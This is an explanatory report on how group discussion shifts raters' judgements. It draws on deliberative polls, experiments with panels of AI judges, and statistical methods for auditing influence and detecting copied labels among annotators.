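Deliberative polls show how opinions change in more carefully run discussions. The organizers survey a broadly representative group of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed two online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 2022 on safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 on policies for generative AI. Their data cover 6,342 people for the first and 1,529 for the second, including people who took the surveys before and after but got no briefing or discussion.

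Goyal and colleagues examined whether people changed their order of support for a proposal or all shifted the same way. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently pairs of people keep their order. For example, a pair keeps its order if Ben supports a proposal more strongly than Chloe both before and after the discussion. A tau of 1 means every pair kept its order, even if everyone moved towards the middle. On 97% of questions in the 2022 event and 93% in the 2023 event, tau was lower among those who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys.

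Deliberation therefore reordered people's opinions more than asking them twice did. Goyal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that participants engaged with the arguments, because a uniform drift towards the average would not have changed the order. But they compared people across all the discussion groups, so the order would also have changed if each group had followed its own most persuasive member, since some groups would have moved up and others down.

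A third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities, had 617 participants and 116 discussion groups. A language model coded 6,232 statements from the transcripts for whether they supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified them, and whether they added anything new. Where speakers expressed more support, the group's opinions tended to move further in favor, even among members who had not spoken on that topic. This link was stronger when speakers gave better reasons, but new information did not strengthen it in the same way.

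This looks more like persuasion than pressure, though it does not prove that the speeches changed anyone's mind. Goyal and colleagues accounted for people's earlier opinions, but a group's speakers and silent members may still have been responding to the same thing. The researchers also studied groups as a whole, so their results cannot show whether one person did most of the persuading. The format made that harder for one person to do, because an automated moderator ran a speaking queue and limited each turn to 45 seconds, controls that workplace meetings rarely have.

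Group members can change each other's minds without making their answers more accurate overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate in which two AI systems argued for opposite answers to a factual question. In one condition, small groups then discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate appeared to help these participants, whose accuracy went from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2%. This small change does not show that nobody was influential, because some participants may have talked each other into the right answer while others talked each other out of it.

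A 2000 study of medical reviewers, which Stelmakh and colleagues cite, shows how discussion can produce agreement without improving judgement. Pairs of reviewers who discussed the quality of a patient's care came to agree more with each other, but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had moved both reviewers in each pair closer to the right answer, agreement between pairs should also have increased.

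Discussion has helped in other settings. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) cite several experiments in which small groups each agreed on an estimate, and the average of these estimates was more accurate than the average of a large independent crowd. Lorenz and colleagues' participants saw only numbers, which may explain some of the difference, because they couldn't check the reasoning behind them.

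### Panels of AI models

Developers can also use AI models as judges, and researchers have begun to study how those models influence each other. Researchers can give a model a particular belief and rerun the same discussion with one judge changed, which nobody can do with people. However, the results are not evidence of how often human raters yield to another rater.

Carro and colleagues repeated their debate experiment with panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They gave two copies a true background belief and the third a false one, or the reverse. The copies read the debate and answered separately, then discussed it over three rounds. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

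The majority usually prevailed over a single dissenter, but the dissenter sometimes won. Panels in which two judges started with the true belief had a correct majority 92.6% of the time before discussion, but gave the correct answer only 81.9% of the time after they had to reach a consensus. The requirement to agree therefore seems to have let a single mistaken judge overturn a correct majority in roughly one panel in ten.

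In the three-judge panels, lone dissenters with the true belief switched answers more often than those with the false belief (25.8% versus 17.7% of the time). Panels of seven copies showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas. This reversal was clear with seven judges but could be due to chance with three. Because the models and personas changed together, it is unclear whether one or both caused the reversal. The prompts told judges to argue from their assigned belief but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so the switching rates partly reflect how the models interpreted that instruction.

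Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three small models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, discuss their answers until they agreed. The models estimated how many discs were in a jar, rated conference papers, looked for sabotage by an AI agent and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, their agreed answer was more accurate on average than the mean of their separate answers. The researchers also tried panels of three copies of the same model on two of the tasks, and discussion brought those panels no clear benefit.

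After the sabotage discussions, the researchers asked each model for its own rating again and said it could choose any value. In 417 of 447 cases, the model repeated the value the panel had agreed on. At least for these models, then, a second rating collected after a discussion is not independent of that discussion.

On three of the four tasks, the panel would have been more accurate if it had followed its best single model instead of the group's agreed answer. Google's model was the most accurate on the jars and football tasks and Anthropic's on the papers task, so nobody could have known in advance which one to follow.

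### How far this applies to paid raters

Holding a central position has the best experimental support as a way for one person to influence others, because Becker and colleagues assigned that position at random. Speaking first has much weaker support. Requiring a consensus had a large effect on Carro and colleagues' AI panels, but they did not test that rule on their human groups. When human raters disagree, the rule forces someone to give way but does not determine who.

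The evidence on whether confidence makes a member more influential is less direct. Butera and colleagues describe a 1974 variation on the blue slides in which the two confederates varied their answers with brightness, for example by saying "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones. Participants thought these confederates were more confident than ones who always said "green", and gave more "green" answers themselves. But the confederates' answers also made more sense, so confidence may not have been the reason. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites research in which people changed their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others were. In Carro and colleagues' AI panels, dissenters who gave in had been only slightly less confident than those who kept their position, at 77.8 against 80.8 out of 100.

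Paid raters could be easier to sway than the people in these experiments because their task is more ambiguous. The color of a blue slide is obvious, but even the screened experts in Jha's study often disagreed about chatbot responses. Most participants in the experiments were also strangers with nothing to lose by disagreeing, while a rater may work under the same team lead for months.

Pay could add to this. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that people who could see each other's estimates moved towards the group average when their pay depended on their own accuracy. Raters whom a vendor may drop for disagreeing have a more direct reason to conform. On the other hand, raters know their guidelines well and may have written down a private label first. Stelmakh and colleagues' reviewers had done much the same, and whoever opened the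 discussion did not easily sway them.

The laboratory figures therefore suggest a range to plan for rather than a single expected rate for a rating team. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe label 1,000 items, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana on 200 of them. If Ben and Chloe each switch to Ana's label 5% of the time, about as often as Moscovici and Personnaz's participants said "green", and they decide independently, at least one of them will switch on about 20 items. One switch is enough to give Ana the majority, so she changes about 2% of the group's labels. If she is a team lead with as much influence as Moscovici and Lage's majority of four, which moved people 40% of the time, she changes about 128 labels.

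An auditor would probably notice 128 reversals in Ana's favor, but 20 would be much harder to find because raters also change answers for reasons unrelated to her. Markiewicz and colleagues' raters, for example, changed some of their answers when they labeled the same dialogues twice.

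## Measuring who moved whom from labels before and after discussion

When raters label an item before and after discussing it, an auditor can see who switched and whose label they switched to. This rules out many explanations that final labels alone leave open, though it doesn't prove that one rater moved another. The order of collection matters as much as the statistics, because nobody can recover a rater's private label once that rater has heard a colleague's opinion.

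### Collecting the labels

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, ran a study that an auditor can copy almost step for step. They recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task, workers judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they judged whether a sentence meant that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The work ran in four stages that began an hour apart:

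1. Each worker labeled ten texts alone, gave a confidence level and highlighted the words that supported the label.
2. Software put the workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Everyone had to post at least one comment explaining their label.
3. After at least one more comment, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the text as "irresolvable".
4. The workers saw each other's final answers and explained why they had changed or kept their own.

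A rating team can follow the same order. It can also log what each rater saw and when, and have raters label a set of items twice without any discussion.

No colleague or team lead should be able to see a rater's first label before the discussion, and nobody should be able to change it afterwards. Raters should also have no reason to guess what their colleagues will say. If every disagreement leads to an extra meeting, a tired rater may pick the popular answer to avoid one. Schaekermann and colleagues gave workers with few disagreements other texts to label, so that agreeing saved nobody any work.

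A confidence rating and a one-sentence reason help the auditor interpret a switch. Suppose Ben first chooses response 2 because "it gives the right dose", then changes his label after Ana points out that the dose is for an adult. His written reason shows that he had misread the response. If he had written that response 2 was kinder in tone, and nobody discussed tone, his switch would be harder to explain as persuasion.

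Random assignment to groups stops the auditor from confusing a forceful rater with persuadable colleagues. A team lead who always works with new hires will seem influential if new hires often change their labels with anyone. If the lead meets a random selection of colleagues, and those colleagues also meet each other without the lead, the auditor can compare how often they switch with and without the lead. In fixed groups, raters also carry opinions from one meeting to the next. The two experts in He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, met weekly for six months to label tutoring transcripts and discuss their disagreements. After a few months, even a label sealed before discussion partly reflects what a colleague said in earlier meetings.

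The log should record when each rater opened an item, which labels and comments were on the screen, who attended the discussion and who first proposed the final label. *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, shows why these details matter. In training, candidates for labeling the discussions agreed with a reference set of labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after they had seen the reference and revised their answers. The researchers warn against treating the higher figure as independent agreement. The reference had also changed over time, so they recalculated the agreement figures using the version each candidate had seen. The figures changed by less than one percentage point, but the team could check this only because it had kept the old versions.

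After the discussion, raters should label the item privately again before the team records a group label. If Ben still chooses response 2 privately but the group then votes unanimously for response 1, he probably gave way without being convinced. A private switch to response 1 is less informative, because some people will repeat the agreed answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Schaekermann and colleagues hid the revised answers until everyone had submitted one, and offered the "irresolvable" option to reduce the pressure to agree.

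Having raters label some items twice without discussion gives an estimate of how many labels would change anyway. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase that annotators could label "annoying", one annotator changed 19 of 80 labels on hidden repeats and the other changed 13. The second annotator also used the "annoying" label more often in a batch labeled on a different day, on 10.0% of recent papers against 5.6% before. The undiscussed items should therefore be labeled in the same sessions as the discussed ones. The same raters should label both, since experience affects people differently. When Markiewicz and colleagues had people label the same dialogues twice, the average number of consequences of manipulation that experts listed rose from 2.28 to 3.27, while the non-experts' average hardly changed (2.45 to 2.51).

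### What happened when crowdworkers discussed their labels

Schaekermann and colleagues formed 418 groups of three from 316 people, so many people took part in more than one group. They kept 308 groups for analysis. Of these, 206 were split two against one. The other 102 had lost a member and were split one against one.

The researchers had to drop any group whose lone dissenter had left, because the remaining two members already agreed. This could bias the results. If dissenters who disliked being outnumbered were more likely to leave, those who stayed were unusually determined. An auditor should therefore record who missed a discussion and their private label.

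Two comparison groups relabeled the texts without discussion. One group of 24 people received no information about others' labels, while the other 26 people first saw that others had disagreed with them. On the 25 sentences with a known right answer, workers who discussed their labels became more accurate, but neither comparison group improved detectably. This suggests that the discussion itself helped, beyond any effect of relabeling or learning that others disagreed. However, the comparison groups were so small that a modest effect of either could easily have gone undetected.

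Labels can also change when no colleague takes part in the discussion. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) repeated the two tasks with an AI system that questioned people about their reasons. On the task about people and places, participants changed their labels more often than Schaekermann and colleagues' workers had, and 64.79% of their labels were correct afterwards, compared with 48.86% in the earlier study. The two studies recruited different people years apart, so the gap may not be entirely due to the AI. Still, having to defend an answer seems to make people reconsider it. To isolate a colleague's influence, an auditor could ask raters to justify some undiscussed labels before relabeling them.

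Schaekermann and colleagues tested 136 groups split two against one and found no significant difference between the number that settled on the majority's label and the number that did not (p = 0.44). The reported statistic corresponds to a split of 73 to 63, but doesn't show which outcome was more common. The researchers take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged people from blindly following the majority.

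That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that one person was as persuasive as two, because the "anything else" category includes groups that never agreed as well as groups that adopted the dissenter's label. If 50% of groups followed the majority, 40% stayed divided and 10% followed the dissenter, the test would give much the same result. An auditor should count the three outcomes separately.

The study also gives a good reason not to judge influence by how much people talk. For each group, the researchers divided the quietest member's word count by the most talkative member's. Groups with more unequal contributions were more likely to agree, and when they agreed, they were more likely to be right. In the fitted model, if the most talkative member wrote twice as many words as the quietest, the odds of a correct result were about five and a half times what they were when everyone wrote the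 same amount. This estimate is very imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a thirtyfold one. Still, the estimated effect is the opposite of what we would expect if talkative members usually led groups to wrong answers. Someone who has spotted the crucial detail may need more words to explain it.

### Estimating influence from graded scores

When raters use a graded scale, an auditor can estimate how much weight one rater gave to another's opinion. Suppose five raters score a response for harm from 1 to 7. Rater 4 privately gives it 6 and everyone else gives it 3. After the discussion, rater 2 has moved from 3 to 5.

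*Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* uses a simple formula for what happens when one person listens to another:

new score = old score + *w* × (speaker's score − old score)

The weight *w* is 0 if the listener ignores the speaker and 1 if the listener fully adopts the speaker's score. Here 5 = 3 + *w* × (6 − 3), so rater 2 gave rater 4's score a weight of 2/3. Rater 2 divided the remaining 1/3 among their own opinion and those of the other three raters. All four of those opinions were 3, so the division cannot be determined from the scores.

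This is a special case of the DeGroot model, in which each person's new score is a weighted average of everyone's current scores. For rater 2, it is

*x*₂(new) = *w*₂₁*x*₁ + *w*₂₂*x*₂ + *w*₂₃*x*₃ + *w*₂₄*x*₄ + *w*₂₅*x*₅

where *x*₁ is rater 1's current score, *w*₂₁ is the weight that rater 2 gives it, and so on. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, the psychologist John French proposed an early version as a way to measure social power. Morris DeGroot later generalized it as a method for experts to combine their probability estimates.

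On most items, the other raters will not all give the same score. Rater 2 then has four unknown weights, since the fifth follows from the other four, and a single item gives only one equation. The auditor needs at least four items with score patterns that differ enough, and in practice many more, because people are inconsistent and scales are coarse. If rater 2 rounded to the nearest whole number, a score of 5 could mean anything from 4.5 to 5.5, which would put rater 4's weight anywhere from 1/2 to 5/6.

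Influence can also travel through other people. Suppose Ben and Chloe each hear only Ana, Ana hears both of them, and everyone repeatedly averages their own opinion with those they hear, giving each equal weight. Proskurnikov and Tempo work through a group with this structure, in which all three people end up with the same score. That score is a weighted average of their starting scores, with Ana's counting for 3/7 and each of the others' for 2/7. If Ana starts at 6 and the others at 3, they settle on about 4.3, while a simple average would be 4. Part of Ana's influence on Ben comes from her repeating what he told her, both to Chloe and back to him.

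In the DeGroot model, a group like this always reaches agreement if its members talk for long enough. Real groups often don't. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended the model by letting people hold on to their first opinion:

new score = *λ* × (weighted average of current scores) + (1 − *λ*) × (own first score)

The number *λ* is the rater's susceptibility to influence. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models, explains that a person with a *λ* of 0 always keeps their original opinion, while a person with a *λ* of 1 is fully open to influence. If everyone's *λ* is 1, the formula is the same as DeGroot's.

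The same switch can have different explanations under the two models. Suppose rater 4 never moves from 6. Under DeGroot's model, rater 2 might give rater 4's score a weight of 2/3 and his own current score a weight of 1/3. He goes from 3 to 5 after one round of discussion, to about 5.7 after another, and eventually to 6. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's model, he might have a *λ* of 2/3 and listen only to rater 4. He again goes from 3 to 5, but then stays there, because his first score keeps a weight of 1/3 in every round. A single label after the discussion doesn't show whether a rater had settled on a compromise or was still giving way when the meeting ended. If the team holds two rounds of discussion and collects a private label after each, the second label would probably be 6 under DeGroot's model and 5 under Friedkin and Johnsen's.

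Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, tested the extended model on undergraduates in groups of three or four. Each student privately answered a question about dividing a resource, such as how to split new faculty positions among three departments. The groups talked for up to 30 minutes, and the students then answered privately again. Finally, each student divided 100 imaginary chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each member had influenced their answer.

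The researchers used the chips as weights to predict each student's final answer, without adjusting the model to fit the results. Across four experiments, the correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. These correlations are high partly because students who knew they had barely changed their answer would give themselves most of the chips, so the weights already contained information about the change the model was supposed to predict. Friedkin and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reported weights and studied only laboratory groups.

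In another experiment, the students worked on a problem with a provably correct answer, and 34.6% of them got it wrong on their own. Twenty-seven of the 30 groups reached agreement, all on the correct answer. In such a group, the others would have given a large weight to a student who had solved the problem, and they would have been right to do so.

### Counting how often a lone dissenter wins

When raters choose between two responses, there is no halfway point for them to move to, so averaging describes their choice poorly. The auditor can instead count how often the group ended up with one rater's label on items where that rater had privately disagreed with everyone else.

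In an invented example, a group of five has 60 such items. Rater 4 was the sole dissenter on 20 of them, and the other four members account for the remaining 40.

| Sole dissenter | Group adopted the dissenter's label | Group kept the majority's label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 4 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| One of the other four | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Rater 4's label prevailed 60% of the time, and his colleagues' labels 15%. If the group takes a majority vote after discussion, at least two people must have switched to his label in each of the 12 cases where it prevailed.

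Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this result would be if it made no difference who the dissenter was. Dissenters won on 18 of the 60 items. If those wins had been spread across the items at random, rater 4 would have had about six of them. The test calculates the share of all possible arrangements of the wins in which he has 12 or more. This share, the one-sided p-value, is about 0.0006.

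The auditor might have accused any other member who showed the same pattern. Multiplying the p-value by five allows for this and gives about 0.003, which is still strong evidence. The auditor would not need this correction if a colleague had complained about rater 4 before anyone looked at the labels. An auditor who searches many groups for a suspect will need a larger correction.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose the items come in pairs that raise the same issue, such as whether to mask a slur, and the group settles both with one argument. The 60 items are then only 30 decisions, of which rater 4 won 6 out of 10 and the others 3 out of 20. The p-value rises to 0.018, or about 0.09 after multiplying by five, which is rather weak evidence. Stelmakh and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiment on conference reviewing because the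 same reviewers discussed several papers. They repeated the analysis on 937 of their 1,544 papers, chosen so that they had asked no reviewer to join more than one discussion, and reached the same conclusions. An auditor can do the same by keeping one item from each set of related items and running the test again.

The test also pools the other four members. One of them might be a new hire who dissented alone on 25 items and never prevailed, while the other three together prevailed on 6 of their 15. Compared with those three, rater 4's record of 12 out of 20 is unremarkable (p = 0.20), and the new hire is the unusual member. Listing each member's results separately would show this.

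Even if the numbers are reliable, rater 4 may have dissented on items where it was easier to persuade colleagues. If he mostly disagrees when he has caught a factual error, his colleagues can check it and will often agree. The direction of his dissent may matter too. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers showed reviewers scores from fictitious colleagues. The reviewers lowered their score 64% of the time if it had started high, but raised it only 24% of the time if it had started low. If raters behave similarly, someone who usually dissents on the harsher side will persuade colleagues more often than a lenient dissenter who argues just as well. The auditor should compare rater 4 with colleagues who dissented in the same direction and on the same kind of item.

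### Checking the dissenter's wins with a fresh panel

Rater 4's colleagues may have followed him because he was usually right. *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (2020) studied teams of four that answered trivia questions, first separately and then together. A member's performance and confidence best predicted how much influence the others gave them. Either expertise or confidence can therefore produce the pattern in the table, but only expertise is a good reason to follow someone.

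The auditor can tell them apart by giving a fresh panel the 12 items on which the group switched to rater 4's label. Because there are only two possible labels, a panel that disagrees with rater 4 agrees with the labels his four colleagues gave before the discussion.

Suppose the panel's majority sides with rater 4 on 10 of the 12 items. The group's majority then agreed with the panel on two items before the discussion and on 10 after it, so by this standard rater 4 corrected his group. If the panel instead sides with him on three items, the group majority's agreement with the panel fell from nine items to three, and he seems to have talked his colleagues out of labels that most independent raters would have given.

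Even good panels make mistakes, so neither 12 nor zero is a realistic benchmark. A panel whose majority is right 84% of the time, like the five independent raters in the earlier example, would side with rater 4 on about 10 items if he were right on all 12, and on about two if he were wrong on all of them. A panel equally likely to side with or against him on each item would side with him on three or fewer about 7% of the time by chance. Three out of 12 is therefore a warning sign, but on its own it is weaker evidence than the test of how often he won.

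For comparison, the auditor should mix the 12 items with the eight that rater 4 lost, the 40 on which his colleagues dissented and some on which everyone agreed, without telling the panel which are which. If the panel also sides with the other dissenters on a quarter of their items, rater 4's judgement is no worse than his colleagues', and he is just better at getting his way. The panel may also agree with many of the dissents that the group dismissed, which would mean that the group has been ignoring good objections from everyone except rater 4.

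The panel's members should not discuss the items with each other. Rastogi and colleagues cite three experiments on grant reviewing in which separate panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it. If discussion can push each group in a different direction, a panel that has discussed the items is a poor standard for judging the original group.

The panel also needs the knowledge the task requires. If rater 4 is a nurse and the items concern medicines, five people without medical training may side against him when he is right. If the labels apply the designers' policy, the panel must receive the same guidelines and briefings as the original group.

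A panel can tell whether rater 4's influence improved the labels, but not how he exerted it. He may have bullied his colleagues into the right answer, or argued fairly and sincerely for the wrong one. If the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, any persuasion distorts them, even if the panel agrees with him.

According to *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), discussion also tends to concentrate influence in a few members, even when a group has no formal structure. This concentration can make the group more or less accurate, as can a central position in a network.

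### Deciding at random whether the dissenter takes part

The surest way to find out whether rater 4 changes his group's labels is to choose at random which discussions he joins. He votes on every item, but the other raters discuss about half of them without him and without learning what he thinks.

Suppose rater 4 is the sole dissenter on 200 items. He joins the discussion of 100, and the group adopts his label on 30 of them. The group discusses the other 100 without him and adopts his label on 12, because his colleagues persuaded each other or changed their minds on a second reading. His presence therefore raises the adoption rate of his label by 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29 points. An auditor who counted only the 30 adoptions would attribute all of them to his influence, although 12 would probably have happened without him.

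Rater 4's absence also makes the group smaller, which may change how it behaves. In Schaekermann and colleagues' study, for example, groups split two against one were less likely to agree than those split one against one. To allow for this, the team can excuse each member at random on some items, which also avoids singling out rater 4, and compare the effect of his absence with that of his colleagues' absences.

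Raters will not always follow the coin toss, just as Stelmakh and colleagues' reviewers did not always open a discussion when asked. The auditor should compare the items rater 4 was assigned to discuss with those he wasn't, even if he missed some of the discussions. If the auditor compared items by actual attendance instead, and rater 4 had skipped the ones he found dull, the two groups would differ in more than whether he took part.

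Rater 4's influence may also carry over between items. If he convinced his colleagues last week that shorter responses are better, they will still favor shorter responses when he is out of the room, and the experiment will underestimate his effect. Rastogi and colleagues avoided a similar problem by assigning each reviewer and each paper to only one version of their experiment. A rating company with enough staff could do the same by placing rater 4 in some randomly chosen groups and keeping him out of others.

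This kind of experiment shows that rater 4 has an effect, but not whether his colleagues respond to his arguments or his rank. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment at a 2022 artificial intelligence conference shows how to separate the two. Reviewers scored each paper alone, then discussed it in writing. They could see each other's names for only a random half of the papers. Senior reviewers could make the same arguments either way, but their colleagues knew who was senior only when names were visible.

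The researchers looked at papers with at least one senior and one junior reviewer, 242 with reviewers' names visible and 242 with names hidden, and checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. When names were visible, a senior reviewer's score was closest on 50% of papers and a junior reviewer's on 25%, with the rest tied. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 30%. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Senior reviewers posted fewer messages when their names were visible (0.40 per paper, against 0.49 when hidden), so talking more does not explain the result.

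The effect of rank may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Senior reviewers wrote about 63% of the reviews in the half with visible names and 60% in the other half, so decisions in the first half would have been near a senior reviewer's score slightly more often even if seeing names had no effect. Hiding names also doesn't always hide rank. Some reviewers told the researchers that well-known academics had revealed their identities in anonymous discussions to get their way. Raters who share an office would probably recognize their team lead's opinions without a name, so hiding names suits remote teams that discuss items in writing.

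## Testing for copied or shared judgement when only final labels survive

An auditor who has no private labels can still look for dependence, meaning that two raters agree more often than they would if each had judged the items alone. The raters must have recorded their final labels separately, not settled them in a consensus meeting. Dependence is weaker evidence than a switch, because it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

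### Raters whose scores move together

KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, studied people who copied each other's product ratings to get paid without doing the work. Copiers often changed some scores slightly to hide the copying, so a search for identical answers would have missed them. The table shows how five people rated five items from 1 to 10. Raters 3, 4 and 5 belonged to one copying group.

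| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Rater 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rater 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The group had no interest in how the products fared, but its copying still changed the results. The five scores for T5 average 4.0. If we count the group's repeated 5 only once, the remaining scores of 2, 3 and 5 average 3.3.

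To find such groups, the researchers first subtract each item's mean from every score it received. All five raters gave T2 at least 6, so two high scores for it are little evidence of copying. After the subtraction, rater 3's scores become −0.8, 1, −1.4, −1.4 and 1, which show where that rater was harsher or more generous than average.

The researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of raters:

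similarity = sum of (*a* × *b*) ÷ (√(sum of *a*²) × √(sum of *b*²))

Here *a* and *b* are the two raters' adjusted scores for the same item. The result is 1 if the raters depart from the average in the same pattern, about 0 if their departures are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers flag any pair above 0.85.

Five items are far too few for this. In the table, raters 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.66, below the threshold, and raters 4 and 5 have only 0.15. Rater 2, who copied nobody, is slightly more similar to rater 5 than rater 4 is, at 0.17. In KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' simulations, the method was at least 99% accurate once each person had rated at least 25 items.

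The researchers' real data came from an e-commerce company and covered 123 raters and 20 items. Afterwards, 36 raters admitted to copying, in about six groups of two to 11 people. The method found 94.74% of the copiers, and 85.71% of the people it flagged were copiers. These percentages fit 42 flagged people, including 36 copiers, and two missed copiers, which makes 38 copiers in total, two more than the paper reports. The researchers suggest that some of the other six people flagged may have copied without admitting it.

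Copying was unusually common in this dataset, so in an ordinary workforce a larger share of the flagged raters would probably be innocent. The method wrongly flagged six of 85 apparently innocent raters, or about 7%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, in a workforce of 1,000 with 30 copiers, it would catch about 28 of the copiers and wrongly flag about 68 other people.

KhudaBukhsh and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold by experiment, and other data may need a different one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ACCD*, replaced the preset threshold with a method that sorts raters into clusters. Both approaches still face the main difficulty, which is that people with similar tastes also score alike. The problem is worse when the items have right answers, because two competent raters will agree on most of them.

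### Estimating how often two raters share an answer

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, tried to distinguish agreement due to copying from agreement due to competence. Their method, PROCAP, starts with a baseline, Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model of how raters would label if they worked independently.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has an unrecorded true label and that each rater has a fixed chance of choosing each label when a given one is true. A computer can estimate these chances from the raters' labels alone. It starts with the majority's choice as a provisional truth. It then counts how often each rater matched that truth, re-estimates the truth with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

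PROCAP then gives each pair of raters a number *H*, the probability that they share an answer on any given item instead of labeling it separately. If *p*₀ is how often they would agree when working separately, then

P(agree) = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *p*₀

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 85% of items, each with two possible labels. If both were 80% accurate and their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so *p*₀ is 0.68. The formula gives *H* = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, so we would conclude that they share answers on about half the items.

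If both raters are 90% accurate, *p*₀ is 0.82 and *H* falls to 0.17. If both are about 92% accurate, they would agree 85% of the time without any copying or shared judgement. The same record of agreement can therefore suggest extensive copying or none, depending on how accurate we think the raters are.

The formula also depends on the items being equally difficult. Suppose Ana and Ben never copy, and each gets every easy item right but only 60% of the hard ones. If half the items are easy, each is 80% accurate overall. They will agree on all the easy items and 52% of the hard ones, which is 76% in total. The baseline that ignores difficulty is 68%, so *H* is 0.25 even though neither copied. Song and colleagues show how to use a baseline that allows for difficulty, though they did not test it.

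Chance produces false positives too. Even if nobody copies, roughly half of all pairs will agree slightly more often than the baseline predicts, which would give them an *H* above zero. PROCAP deals with this by estimating every *H* twice. In the second round, it subtracts a penalty from the model's fit for each pair with an *H* above zero, and the penalty is steeper for pairs whose first estimate was low. For each unit of *H*, the penalty is ten times as large for a pair that started at 0.05 as for one that started at 0.5. As a result, most low estimates drop to exactly zero, while high ones stay above zero.

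The size of the penalty matters, so the researchers try several sizes and choose between them with a standard criterion, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A model does better on this criterion when it fits the data more closely and flags fewer pairs.

PROCAP needs many items that both members of a pair labeled. Song and colleagues simulated ten raters with between 25 and 1,000 items, and with a suitable baseline, the method identified the copying pairs better as the number of items grew. They give no minimum, but in two of their real datasets the average pair had only about 10 items in common in one and about 16 in the other, which they suspect was too few for accurate estimates.

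With 100 shared items, the 95% range for Ana and Ben's *H* runs roughly from 0.31 to 0.75 if both are 80% accurate. If both are 90% accurate, it runs from zero to about 0.56, so the auditor could not rule out that they worked independently. With 1,000 shared items, the range at 90% accuracy narrows to about 0.04 to 0.29. These ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats the raters' accuracy as known.

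### How the choice of baseline changes the suspects

Song and colleagues tested PROCAP with three versions of the Dawid-Skene model on a public dataset called bluebird, in which 39 people each labelled 108 images as showing either an Indigo Bunting or a Blue Grosbeak. The last column shows how often each version recovered the right bird under the assumption that nobody copied.

| Baseline | Assumption about raters | Pairs flagged, of 741 | Correct labels |
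|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All are equally accurate | 446 | 74.1% |
| Homogeneous | Each has their own accuracy | 305 | 58.3% |
| General | Each has their own accuracy for each bird | 0 | 88.0% |

An auditor using the simplest baseline would have accused 60% of the pairs of sharing answers, while one using the most general model would have accused nobody. The researchers regard zero as the right result because the general model fits the data well. That seems likely, since two people who tend to call any blue bird a bunting will often agree and make the same mistakes even if they have never met, and only the general model allows for such a habit. But there is no separate record of whether anyone copied.

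A more realistic baseline can increase the number of flagged pairs. In another dataset, 53 people decided whether photos showed ducks, and PROCAP with the general baseline flagged 301 of 1,310 pairs. When the researchers gave the model the true share of duck photos, it flagged 878 pairs. The accuracy of its inferred labels rose from 60.4% to 91.3%, which suggests that the additional dependence was real.

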